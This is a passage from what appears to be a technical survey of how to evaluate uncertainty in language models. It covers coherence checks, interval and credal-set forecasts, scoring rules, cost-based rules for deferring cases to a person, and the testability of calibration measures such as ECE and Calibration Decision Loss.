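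The order of the options also affects the reported probabilities. On CLINC150, shuffling the specific labels changed Jev's direct probabilities by 0.062, much less than the disagreement of 0.349 between forms. On a collection of factual questions, shuffling changed them by 0.168, which is closer to the disagreement of 0.219 between forms. An evaluator who doesn't test the effect of shuffling might attribute a difference to the hierarchy when it comes from the order of the options.

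### Structural coherence, faithfulness and usefulness

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, combine coherence checks with more familiar measures. They divide their tests into three groups:

- **Structural coherence** concerns the rules of probability. Confidences in all the different answers to a question should sum to one. Confidence in a two-step question should equal the confidence in the first step times the confidence in the second given the first. It should also not exceed the confidence in the second step alone, once the model knows the answer to the first.
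- **Faithfulness** means that confidence stays the same when an evaluator rewords the question or the answer without changing its meaning.
- **Usefulness** covers calibration and AUROC, which both require labels.

The main experiment compared three ways of measuring a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model's confidence in its answers. In the first, the model wrote its confidence as a number. In the second, it judged its answer true or false, and the confidence was the normalized probability of "True". The third method sampled 16 answers and used the share that agreed with the given answer. Calibration error here is the root-mean-square version of ECE.

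| Measure | Written number | Probability of "True" | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the total from one | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Error in the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The model gave nearly full confidence to whichever answer it had just produced, so a total can exceed one by five, as when six different answers each get 1.0. This also explains why written confidence had the smallest error in the product rule, since $1=1\times1$ holds however wrong the answers are. Neither that small error nor the zero in the last column is evidence that the answers fit together, because the shares of a sample always sum to one.

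Matta and colleagues argue that popular confidence measures appear calibrated while violating the rules of probability. Their results only partly support this, because the first two methods were badly calibrated and even the third had an error of 0.251. Jev's results on CLINC150 are a clearer example of calibration without coherence.

When confidence was measured by the share of samples, the model was more confident in the full two-step question than in its easier second step in 31 percent of cases. Sampling noise could account for some of these reversals. If the true share is 0.8 for both questions, two sets of 16 samples will give the full question the higher share 41 percent of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues describe many of the reversals as large, but they report no noise floor. They did find that sensitivity to paraphrase rose with more samples, from 0.438 with 4 to 0.508 with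 16.

A violation can also come from the readout. The share of samples measures how often a model produces an answer, which equals its degree of belief only if it samples answers in proportion to its beliefs. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume this. A violation therefore shows that the beliefs are incoherent, the readout is inaccurate, or both, but not which.

They then tested whether training or prompting changes these results, using 200 questions per task. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule error from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrase. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with additional training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original, 0.325 compared with 0.365. But its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance,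 and its product-rule error grew by 15 percent. The paper's summary says that common interventions leave structural violations unchanged, but product-rule error fell in the first comparison and rose in the second.

### Using coherence checks without labels

A coherence check is cheap and can run on live cases before anyone knows the right answers. All 3,360 of Li and colleagues' requests to Jev cost less than eight cents in total. A check also gives a minimum error for each individual case, which ECE cannot do. If a statement and its negation get probabilities that sum to $1+d$, their errors relative to the true probabilities sum to $d$, so at least one answer is off by at least $|d|/2$. In the example with 0.7 and 0.6, at least one answer must be off by at least 0.15, whatever the true probability is.

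A mismatch is less clearly a good reason to defer. Jev's negation mismatch averaged 0.142 when its answer to the single-label question was between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when that answer was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Much of the mismatch therefore occurs in cases that a confidence threshold would defer anyway. In two of Joy's three collections, Jev's direct and reconstructed probabilities disagreed somewhat more when the direct answer was wrong than when it was right, but in the third they disagreed slightly less.

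A system can also pass every check without being informative or accurate. If it gives one third to each of three labels and two thirds to each statement that excludes one label, it satisfies all of Li and colleagues' rules but conveys nothing about the case. A system that always gives 0.9 to a wrong label and 0.05 to each of the other two, and derives every other answer from these three numbers, is coherent but wrong every time. Similarly, a developer who computes the probability of "not supported" as one minus the probability of "supported" removes the sure loss but keeps any error in the first answer.

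## Intervals and sets of probabilities

A system can give coherent answers without showing how little evidence it has. If it reports a probability of 0.5 that a patient has a disease, it may have the records of 200 similar patients, half of whom were ill, or the records of only two. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where the evidence supports both outcomes equally, from ignorance, where there is too little evidence to favor either. A single probability can be the same in both situations, while an interval can differ, for example 0.49 to 0.51 for indifference and 0.2 to 0.8 for ignorance.

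### Lower and upper probabilities

One way to obtain these intervals is to combine the records with a range of prior opinions instead of one. For example, each prior opinion could count as much as three imaginary patients, of whom anywhere from none to all three were ill. With two real patients, one of them ill, the probability of illness then lies between 1/5 and 4/5. With 200 real patients, 100 of them ill, it lies between 100/203 and 103/203, or about 0.49 and 0.51. The weight of three patients is a choice, and a larger weight would widen both intervals.

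A credal set is a set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions that a forecaster uses as one report. Its lower and upper probabilities for an event $A$ are

$$\underline P(A)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}p(A), \qquad \overline P(A)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}p(A).$$

Many authors also include every mixture of the distributions in the set. This changes neither bound, because a mixture's probability for an event lies between those of its components. A credal set assigns no weights to its members, unlike the beta distributions that can represent a word like "maybe". A report of 0.2 to 0.8 therefore doesn't imply that 0.5 is more plausible than 0.25.

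For a yes-or-no event, the interval describes the whole set. With more outcomes, the set can contain information that the intervals for individual outcomes omit. Suppose one distribution gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The interval is 0.4 to 0.6 for the first diagnosis and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second. Adding the bounds would put the probability of the first or second diagnosis between 0.7 and 1.1, but both distributions give 0.9. An evaluator who needs bounds for a combined event should therefore compute them from the distributions, not from the intervals.

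### Calibration for a batch of intervals

No single outcome can contradict a report of 0.2 to 0.8, so calibration again requires many cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a batch of $d$ interval forecasts imprecisely calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower and the sum of the upper probabilities:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \underline p_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^d y_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^d \overline p_i ,$$

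where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happened and 0 if not. Ten forecasts of 0.6 to 0.8 pass if six, seven or eight of the events happen.

Small batches often fail by chance. If each of the ten events has a true probability of 0.7, the number that occur falls outside six to eight about 30 percent of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, the number falls outside 60 to 80 only about 2 percent of the time. Höltgen suggests a related allowance for ordinary forecasts, widening each probability by a margin that shrinks as the batch grows.

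The definition is useful when all the events in a batch matter equally. If each of the ten events causes a loss of 5 when it occurs, a calibrated batch implies a total loss between 30 and 40. Höltgen derives a general range of this kind for total utility. The published formula uses the lower probabilities to calculate the lowest total utility, which is correct when the event is the better outcome. When the event is a harm, the upper probabilities give the lowest total utility.

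The interval from 0 to 1 always passes, because the number of events can't be below zero or above $d$. A system that always reports this interval could therefore be imprecisely calibrated on every batch without using any information about the cases. Calibration of intervals needs to be paired with a measure of how informative they are. The simplest is their average width, which is 0.2 for the ten forecasts above and 1 for this system.

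A narrower interval forecast can be less well calibrated. If six of ten events happen, a forecast of 0.6 to 0.8 for each event contains the observed frequency, but a forecast of 0.65 to 0.75 does not. For single probabilities, a proper scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. No such rule exists for intervals under similar assumptions.

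### Why no simple penalty rewards honest intervals

One workaround is to replace each interval with a single number. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) did this with experts' estimates for a medical expert system so that it could apply the Brier score. But if the evaluator scores the midpoint, the intervals 0.4 to 0.6 and 0 to 1 receive the same penalty.

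Suppose instead that the evaluator uses the Brier score for single numbers and gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 its own penalty, the same whether or not the event happens. A report of exactly 0.5 gets 0.25 in either case, which leaves three possibilities:

- If the interval's penalty is 0.30, a report of 0.5 is certain to do better, so nobody has a reason to report the interval.
- If it is 0.20, a forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 will do better by reporting the interval, which is dishonest.
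- If it is 0.25, the two reports always tie, so an honest interval earns nothing over false precision.

The same dilemma arises if the penalty depends on the outcome. A single number $c$ gets a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ if the event happens and $c^2$ if it doesn't. Plotting one penalty against the other for every $c$ gives a curve that bends toward the origin, and an interval's two penalties give a point on the same plot. If the point is on or above the curve, some single number does at least as well whether or not the event happens. If the point is below the curve, it is also below the curve's tangent at some $c=p$. For a forecaster whose belief is $p$, every point on that tangent has the same expected penalty as reporting $p$, so the forecaster would expect a lower penalty from reporting the interval.

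Philosophers and statisticians have proved several versions of this result. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that a continuous real-valued score must either fail to guarantee that honest reporting is best or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that such scores can reward false precision. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that a continuous score either is trivial or fails to reward calibration in natural decision problems.

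Singh and colleagues prove a stronger conclusion from a stronger demand. They require that an honest report do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. Write $S(Q,y)$ for the penalty for report $Q$ and $V$ for the interval from 0 to 1. The proof compares two forecasters:

1. A forecaster who knows nothing has the credal set $V$, which contains every probability. Reporting $V$ must then be at least as good as reporting a single number $p$, whatever the true probability $q$ is: $E_q[S(V,y)] \le E_q[S(p,y)]$.
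2. A forecaster who believes exactly $p$ must do at least as well by reporting $p$ as by reporting $V$: $E_p[S(p,y)] \le E_p[S(V,y)]$.

Setting $q=p$ in the first inequality shows that the two expected penalties are equal. A forecaster with a precise belief therefore does no better in expectation than one who reports the interval from 0 to 1, so the rule can't be strictly proper.

The difference $E_q[S(p,y)-S(V,y)]$ is a straight line in $q$ that is never negative and is zero at $q=p$. If $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the line must be zero everywhere, so $p$ and $V$ receive the same penalty whichever outcome occurs. Singh and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be the same for all reports. The one exception is that the rule can still penalize a report that gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred.

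### Scores that depend on how the report is used

This proof depends on assuming that an honest report must score best under every distribution in the set. A forecaster with a belief of 0.2 to 0.4 often can't rank two reports, because one scores better if the probability is 0.2 and the other if it is 0.4. The main replies to the impossibility results add a rule for ranking reports in such cases.

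Jason Konek proposed a family of scoring rules based on attitudes to ambiguity. They use the Hurwicz criterion, which gives weight $\alpha$ to the best expected result over the credal set and $1-\alpha$ to the worst. When a forecaster has to report one number under the Brier score, the best report depends on this attitude. With a belief of 0.2 to 0.4, a complete pessimist ($\alpha=0$) does best by reporting 0.4, and a forecaster with $\alpha=0.25$ by reporting 0.35. But a pessimist with a belief of 0.3 to 0.4 also reports 0.4, so the report doesn't reveal the interval. Singh and colleagues prove that their own scores have the same problem under any combination rule that respects unanimous preferences, and they note that the Hurwicz criterion is such a rule.

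In their own proposal, the decision maker who will use the forecast announces how it will combine the distributions in the report and pays the forecaster a share of its gains. The forecaster combines its own beliefs in the same way, so it can't expect to gain by misleading the decision maker. Several reports may still be equally good for the forecaster. To break these ties, the decision maker announces only a probability distribution over combination rules, then draws a rule from it after receiving the report.

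The Brier score shows why this works. Suppose the forecaster believes $l$ to $u$ and reports $l'$ to $u'$, and the decision maker acts on the number $(1-\lambda)l'+\lambda u'$. Let $\delta=l'-l$ and $\varepsilon=u'-u$ be the errors in the two ends. Judged by a belief combined with the same weight, the excess penalty is

$$\bigl((1-\lambda)\,\delta+\lambda\,\varepsilon\bigr)^2 .$$

If $\lambda$ is always ½, this is zero for every report with the right midpoint, so a forecaster who believes 0.4 to 0.6 can report 0.5 at no cost. If the decision maker draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, the average excess penalty is

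$$\frac{\delta^2+\delta\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{3},$$

which is zero only if both ends are right. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster with this belief and found the same pattern. The incentive is weak, however. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 to 0.6 adds only 0.0033 to an expected penalty of about 0.25.

The result also requires the forecaster to judge its reports with the randomly drawn weights. A model trained on outcomes doesn't do this. If an event happens with frequency $p$ in some group of cases, the model's average penalty is $p(1-p)$ plus the average squared distance between $p$ and the number acted on. The penalty is lowest when both ends of the interval equal $p$, so training would tend to shrink the interval to a point. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work.

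In a 2024 paper, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson studied scores for a decision maker who assumes the worst distribution in the set. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of the paper, good scores and calibration don't always occur together for imprecise forecasts, although they do for precise ones. For example, under the Brier score, a worst-case decision maker who receives the interval 0.2 to 0.4 acts on 0.4, so the interval earns the same score as a report of 0.4. But if the event happens 30 percent of the time, only the interval is calibrated. An evaluator of interval forecasts should therefore measure calibration directly and not infer it from a score.

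### Testing a set for a calibrated forecast

Another kind of test checks whether some forecast within the credal set is calibrated. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) does this for a set of classifiers by looking for a single mixture of them that is calibrated on all cases. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) lets the mixture vary from case to case, because different classifiers may be better on different inputs.

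Suppose an event happens in 30 percent of cases of kind A and 70 percent of cases of kind B.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Classifier 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

No fixed mixture of the two classifiers is calibrated, because cases of kind A require all the weight on classifier 1 and cases of kind B require all the weight on classifier 2. Letting the weights depend on the case solves the problem.

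Jürgens and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the weights by minimizing a proper scoring rule, then measure the calibration error of the resulting forecasts. The test estimates how much error chance alone would produce by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the forecasts and recomputing the error. It rejects the set if the real error is unusually large compared with these chance errors. The earlier test estimated the chance errors from random mixtures, which could make a set look better calibrated than it was.

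Failing this test is more informative than passing it. The true probabilities are always calibrated, so if no forecast in the set is calibrated, the set can't contain them. But a set can contain a calibrated forecast without containing the true probabilities. Suppose a system reports 0.2 to 0.6 for cases where the event never happens and 0.4 to 0.8 for an equal number of cases where it always happens. Both intervals contain 0.5, and a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, although the true probabilities of 0 and 1 lie outside the intervals. A set that contains every distribution always passes, so the test also needs to be paired with a measure of the set's width.

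*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) compares credal sets more directly, with separate tests for whether two sets are equal, whether one includes the other and whether they share a distribution. But Jürgens and colleagues point out that this approach requires many outcomes from the same underlying distribution. Someone evaluating a classifier usually has only one outcome for each input.

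### Intervals written by language models

In their main prompt, Yang and colleagues ask a language model to give each candidate answer a probability interval, from the smallest value it considers plausible to the largest it considers defensible. A program checks that the lower probabilities sum to at most one, and prompts the model again if they don't. A larger sum would be incoherent because betting at those prices could guarantee a loss.

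Two other methods produce intervals or similar measures less directly. In one, the evaluator asks for ordinary probabilities several times, from the same model or from different ones, and takes the lowest and highest value for each answer. In the other, the model rates how possible each answer is, and the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. This helps when the list of answers may be incomplete, because the model can rate "a different answer" as fully possible without lowering its other ratings.

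The uncertainty about one answer is the width of its interval. The uncertainty about a whole list of answers is one minus the sum of their lower probabilities, which is an upper limit on the width of the interval for any combination of them. If the lower probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the limit is 0.4.

An artificial task tested whether interval width measures missing knowledge rather than randomness. GPT-5-mini saw examples of a code that shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front. Randomly chosen letters of the output were in lower case, which could not be predicted from any number of examples, but the grading ignored case. With 80 examples in the prompt, raising the share of lower-case letters from 0 to 50 percent steadily increased the uncertainty implied by a single written confidence but hardly changed the widths. With the share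 fixed at 25 percent, adding examples reduced both the error rate and the widths, while the uncertainty implied by the single confidence stayed high.

They then used width to separate right answers from wrong ones on questions with exactly one right answer. The table gives AUROC for 200 questions from each collection, averaged over five repetitions.

| Model and questions | Single written confidence | Width of written interval | Range over five runs |
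|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Written intervals improved AUROC by four to five points for Gemini, but for GPT-5 the differences were about as large as the variation between repetitions. The range over five runs was best for GPT-5 on all three collections but worse than a single written confidence for Gemini on AmbigQA, so neither method is reliably better.

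The intervals also helped explain the models' choices. On AmbigQA, the answer with the highest lower probability, which a cautious decision maker would choose, matched the model's actual answer more often than the one with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability.

These experiments measure ranking and don't show whether the intervals are calibrated. An interval of 0.05 to 0.10 is narrow, but if it is accurate, the answer is almost certainly wrong. Suppose a model gave intervals of 0.3 to 0.4 for answers that were right 80 percent of the time and 0.3 to 0.7 for answers that were right 40 percent of the time. Width would rank the answers well, although the first interval is misleading and the second is uninformative. Before using such intervals with a deferral threshold, an evaluator should group answers with similar intervals and check that the share of right answers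 in each group lies between the group's average lower and upper bounds.

### Intervals from several versions of one model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) instead compute intervals from token probabilities. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, the parts of the model they modify and the sample of training data. Each answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that the five adapters give it.

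The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. If answer A has a probability of 0.55 to 0.70 and the next best has 0.20 to 0.35, the system returns only A. If one adapter disagrees and the intervals widen to 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.60, it returns both. For free text, the method adds up the probabilities of completions with the same meaning. It also adds the total probability of the completions it did not generate to every meaning's upper bound, so the system is less likely to return a single answer when that total is large.

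Manchingal and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, the models committed to an answer 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. The intervals contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 confidence bins without recalibration, and most of the misses were in the most confident bins. When the researchers replaced the passage that a set of reading questions was about, the share of free-text questions on which the models committed to an answer fell from 31–48 percent to 4–8 percent.

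Much of the benefit comes from having five adapters rather than from using intervals. With Gemma-2-9B at 80 percent coverage, ranking by the lower probability and ranking by the entropy of the adapters' average differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point on every collection. The other two models gained up to about 8 points from the intervals on some collections. The midpoint of the interval was also better calibrated than the average on most collections. For Gemma on the reading questions, the ECE was 0.045 for the midpoint and 0.080 for the average.

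Five adapters can agree and still be wrong, because they share an underlying model and its errors. Adding an adapter can widen the interval but never narrow it, because the interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the adapters' probabilities. Widths are therefore comparable only between systems with the same number of adapters.

The commitment rule has no adjustable threshold, which Manchingal and colleagues present as an advantage, but this means that it ignores the cost of errors. If answer A has 0.40 to 0.45 and every other answer stays below 0.35, the system commits to A although A is probably wrong. They also give a version that includes costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one $-\kappa$ and no answer 0, the system commits when

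$$\underline P(A)\ge\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

In their free-text tests, the rule without a threshold led to nearly the same decisions as this one with $\kappa=1$, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is too low for a system where making an error is five times as bad as asking a person a question.

### The deferral rule for intervals

The cost-based rule for deferral extends directly to intervals. Let the threshold again be $t=1-a/w$, where $w$ is the cost of an error and $a$ the cost of asking a person who never errs. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected cost of acting minus the cost of asking is

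$$(1-p)\,w-a=(t-p)\,w .$$

If the interval lies wholly above the threshold $t$, acting has a lower expected loss than asking for every probability in the interval. If it lies wholly below $t$, asking has the lower expected loss. If it straddles $t$, the better choice depends on which probability is right. A cautious system then compares the expected losses under the least favorable probability, $\underline p$, and asks. With $t = 0.8$, it acts when the interval is 0.85 to 0.95 and asks when the interval is 0.70 to 0.96 or 0.30 to 0.60.

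This cautious rule uses only the lower probability, but the upper one can help decide what to do next. If the interval is 0.70 to 0.96, more evidence or computation might raise the lower probability above the threshold. An interval of 0.30 to 0.60 suggests that the answer itself is doubtful, so a person should probably review it right away.

Another rule for intervals that straddle the threshold $t$ is to minimize the greatest possible regret, meaning the extra loss compared with the better choice. The greatest regret is $(t-\underline p)w$ for acting and $(\overline p-t)w$ for asking, so the system should act when the midpoint of the interval is above $t$. With $w=5$ and an interval of 0.70 to 0.96, the greatest regret is 0.5 for acting and 0.8 for asking, so the system acts. This rule sends fewer cases to people, but it treats an interval of 0.70 to 0.96 exactly like a report of 0.83.

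If the expert can also err and is right with a probability between $\underline h$ and $\overline h$, acting is certain to have the lower expected loss only when $\underline p>\overline h-a/w$. Suppose the expert's interval is 0.85 to 0.95 and the loss from asking a question is a fifth of the loss from an error. Acting is then certain to be better only if the system's lower probability is above 0.75, and asking is certain to be better only if its upper probability is below 0.65.

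The cautious rule limits the error rate if the intervals are calibrated on the cases the system accepts. The number of correct answers in those cases is then at least the sum of their lower probabilities, so the error rate is at most one minus the average lower probability. Since every accepted case has a lower probability above $t$, the error rate is below $a/w$, which is 20 percent when $t$ is 0.8.

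An evaluator should check calibration separately on the accepted cases, where the system acts on its answer, because a system can pass on the whole batch and still be overconfident on those cases. Suppose a system reports 0.85 to 0.95 on 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.3 to 0.6 on another 100, of which 60 are right. The intervals predict between 115 and 155 right answers in total, and there are 130, so the batch passes. But the system acts on the first 100 answers and gets 30 wrong. If each error carries a loss of 5 and each question a loss of 1, acting on these answers loses 150, while asking about all of them would have lost 100.

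A cautious system with wide intervals defers every case to a person. System C from the start of the report is right on 45 of 50 easier cases and 25 of 50 harder ones, with a penalty of 1 for each question it sends to a person and 5 for each error. It always defers the harder cases, so its total penalty depends on what it reports for the easier ones.

| Report on the easier cases | Coverage | Cases sent to a person | Total cost |
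|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 100 | 100 |

All four reports are calibrated for these cases. The interval of width 0.10 adds no loss because it leaves every decision unchanged. The interval of width 0.25 leads to as much loss as knowing nothing. Overconfidence would lead to even more, as system A's total of 150 showed. But the comparison assumes that people have time to answer all the questions. If they can answer only 60, a system that defers all 100 leaves 40 cases without a decision.

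A single unusual member of an ensemble can have the same effect as weak evidence. If five adapters give an answer probabilities of 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84, the lower probability is 0.84 and the system acts. Adding a sixth adapter at 0.78 makes it defer, although the average is still 0.87. Developers can remove such an adapter or ignore the most extreme values, but they then need to check the calibration of the narrower intervals. The outlier may have been right in some of the cases where the system no longer defers.

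## Calibration errors that limit losses from decisions

People who act on a system's confidence need to know how much they could lose if it is miscalibrated. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, require a calibration measure to be both testable and actionable. A measure is testable if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value limits the extra loss of someone who treats the reports as true probabilities. ECE is actionable but, for continuous scores, not testable. Most alternatives give up part of one property to gain the other.

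### Errors that change a decision

For example, the deferral threshold is 0.8 when an error has a loss of 5 and a question has a loss of 1. The table shows five groups of 100 answers at this threshold. The extra loss is the loss added by following the system's reports instead of the true frequencies.

| Report | Share right | Gap | System's decision | Cheaper decision | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
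| 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 | act | act | 0 |
| 0.82 | 78% | 0.04 | act | ask | 10 |
| 0.81 | 60% | 0.21 | act | ask | 100 |
| 0.79 | 95% | 0.16 | ask | act | 75 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.30 | ask | ask | 0 |

The ECE over all 500 answers is 0.162. Almost half of it comes from the reports of 0.95 and 0.60, which cause no loss because they fall on the right side of the threshold. An error of only 0.02 in a report of 0.81 can lead to the wrong decision. The loss also depends on how far the true frequency lies beyond the threshold, which is why the answers reported at 0.82 cause a loss of only 10.

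The same reasoning shows why ECE is actionable. Let $t$ be the threshold, $w$ the cost of an error, $c$ a report and $p_c$ the share of right answers among cases with that report. If the system acts when it should ask, then $p_c < t \le c$, and its extra expected cost per case is

$$(t-p_c)\,w \le (c-p_c)\,w .$$

If it asks in a case where it should act, the extra loss is also at most the gap times $w$. The average extra loss per case is therefore at most $w$ times the ECE, whatever the threshold. In the table, this limit is 405 for the 500 answers, and the actual extra loss is 185.

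### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and reports 0.80 for each. Its ECE is 0. If it instead reports 0.79 for the right answers and 0.81 for the wrong ones, each report moves by only 0.01, but the ECE rises to $0.8\times0.21+0.2\times0.81=0.33$, because answers at 0.79 are now always right and answers at 0.81 are always wrong. Rossellini and colleagues use a similar example with a threshold of 0.75.

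Whether binning hides the jump depends on where the bin edges fall. With ten equal bins, an edge at 0.8 separates the two reports, and the binned ECE is 0.33. With nine equal bins, both reports fall into the same bin, and the binned ECE is 0.006. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the binned ECE alternates between 0 and almost 0.5 as the number of bins changes from odd to even.

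Continuous scores make the problem worse, because without binning each case is effectively its own bin. If a perfectly calibrated system's reports are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the sample ECE averages about 0.48, no matter how many cases the evaluator collects.

A better estimator cannot solve this problem in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a theorem about squared ECE. If reports can take every value in some interval around 0.5, for any estimator there are distributions on which its average estimate is wrong by about 0.125 or more, regardless of the sample size. The exception is a system that reports only a few distinct values, such as a language model that writes only 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0.

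### Distance to calibration

Distance to calibration is the smallest average change in a system's reports that would make them perfectly calibrated, so small changes in the reports can change the distance only slightly. In the example, moving the reports of 0.79 and 0.81 to 0.80 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01.

Rossellini and colleagues describe this distance as testable, with an estimation error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ cases. The testable quantity is a relaxed version of it, the lower distance to calibration, which depends only on the reports and outcomes and not on which input produced them. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that the exact distance is NP-hard to compute, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, and that the number of cases needed to estimate it grows with the number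 of possible inputs.

Neither version is actionable. The system that reports 0.79 and 0.81 acts on all 20 wrong answers, for a loss of 100, and asks about all 80 right ones, for a loss of 80, which makes a total of 180. Always asking would have limited the loss to 100, and asking only about the answers at 0.81 would have limited it to 20. With reports of 0.799 and 0.801, the distance would fall to 0.001, but the loss would still be 180.

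### Cutoff and smooth calibration error

Most of these measures fit one formula. Give each report $c$ a weight $g(c)$ between −1 and 1, and compute

$$\bigl|E\,[\,g(c)\,(y-c)\,]\bigr| ,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration error is the largest value that any permitted choice of weights can produce. ECE permits all weights. In the example, a weight of 1 at 0.79 and −1 at 0.81 adds the two gaps and gives 0.33. With so much freedom, the weights can also fit the noise in a sample.

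Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which allows only weights that are 1 inside some interval of reports and 0 outside it. In the example, an interval that contains 0.79 but not 0.81 gives the largest possible value, $0.8\times0.21=0.168$. The measure is actionable in the limited sense that the extra loss per case, compared with the best rule that acts above some cutoff, is at most twice the cutoff error in units of the error cost. The best such rule costs 100 in the example, and the system loses 80 more, which is 0.16 error costs per case and within the limit of 0.336.

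This comparison leaves out rules that act on low reports and ask about higher ones. Suppose a system's reports increase in tiny steps just above 0.8, and the share of right answers alternates between 100 and 60 percent from one value to the next. The errors nearly cancel in every interval, so the cutoff error is very small, but a rule that asked only at the 60 percent values would save 0.5 per case. Rossellini and colleagues consider such rules unrealistic, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

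The estimate from $n$ cases is provably within $(20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n$ of the true cutoff error with probability $1-\delta$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence would take about 200,000 cases under this bound. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, described below, the estimate's standard deviation was about 0.015.

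Smooth calibration error permits only weights that change no faster than the report. The weights at 0.79 and 0.81 can then differ by at most 0.02, and the error is only 0.009. This measure is within a constant factor of the lower distance to calibration and has the same weakness, because smooth weights can't match a deferral rule that changes abruptly at its threshold. The square root of smooth calibration error does limit losses if the user responds suitably to the reports, but its estimation error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving that estimation error takes 16 times as many cases, instead of the four times needed at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

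### Calibration Decision Loss

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) defines Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the most that a user can lose in any decision task by trusting the reports instead of using them in the best possible way. A decision task consists of a set of actions and a payoff between 0 and 1 for each combination of action and outcome. If we divide the losses in the deferral example by 5, the system's extra loss of 160 per 100 answers becomes 0.32 per answer, so its CDL is at least 0.32.

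CDL always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Gopalan and Hu give examples at both ends of this range. If a system always reports 0.50 for an event that happens 55 percent of the time, its ECE is 0.05. A user who must bet for or against the event regards the two bets as equal and may choose the wrong one. The user would then win 45 percent of the time instead of 55, so the CDL is 0.10.

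Now suppose the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high. The ECE is again 0.05. But at any threshold, only about 5 percent of the reports lead to a wrong decision, and the loss from each wrong decision is small because the true probability is close to the threshold. The CDL is about 0.0025, one fortieth of its value in the other example.

CDL fails the test of estimation for the same reason as ECE. For the calibrated system with reports between 1/3 and 2/3, the CDL of a sample is at least 1/9 however large the sample is.

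### Rounding before deciding

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to prove that no measure can be both testable and fully actionable for a user who responds to exact reports. If every report in a sample is different, someone who knew the outcomes could have chosen the best action for each report. A measure that limits the loss from acting on exact reports has to count this missed gain, so it stays above 1/9 on every sample even though the system is perfectly calibrated.

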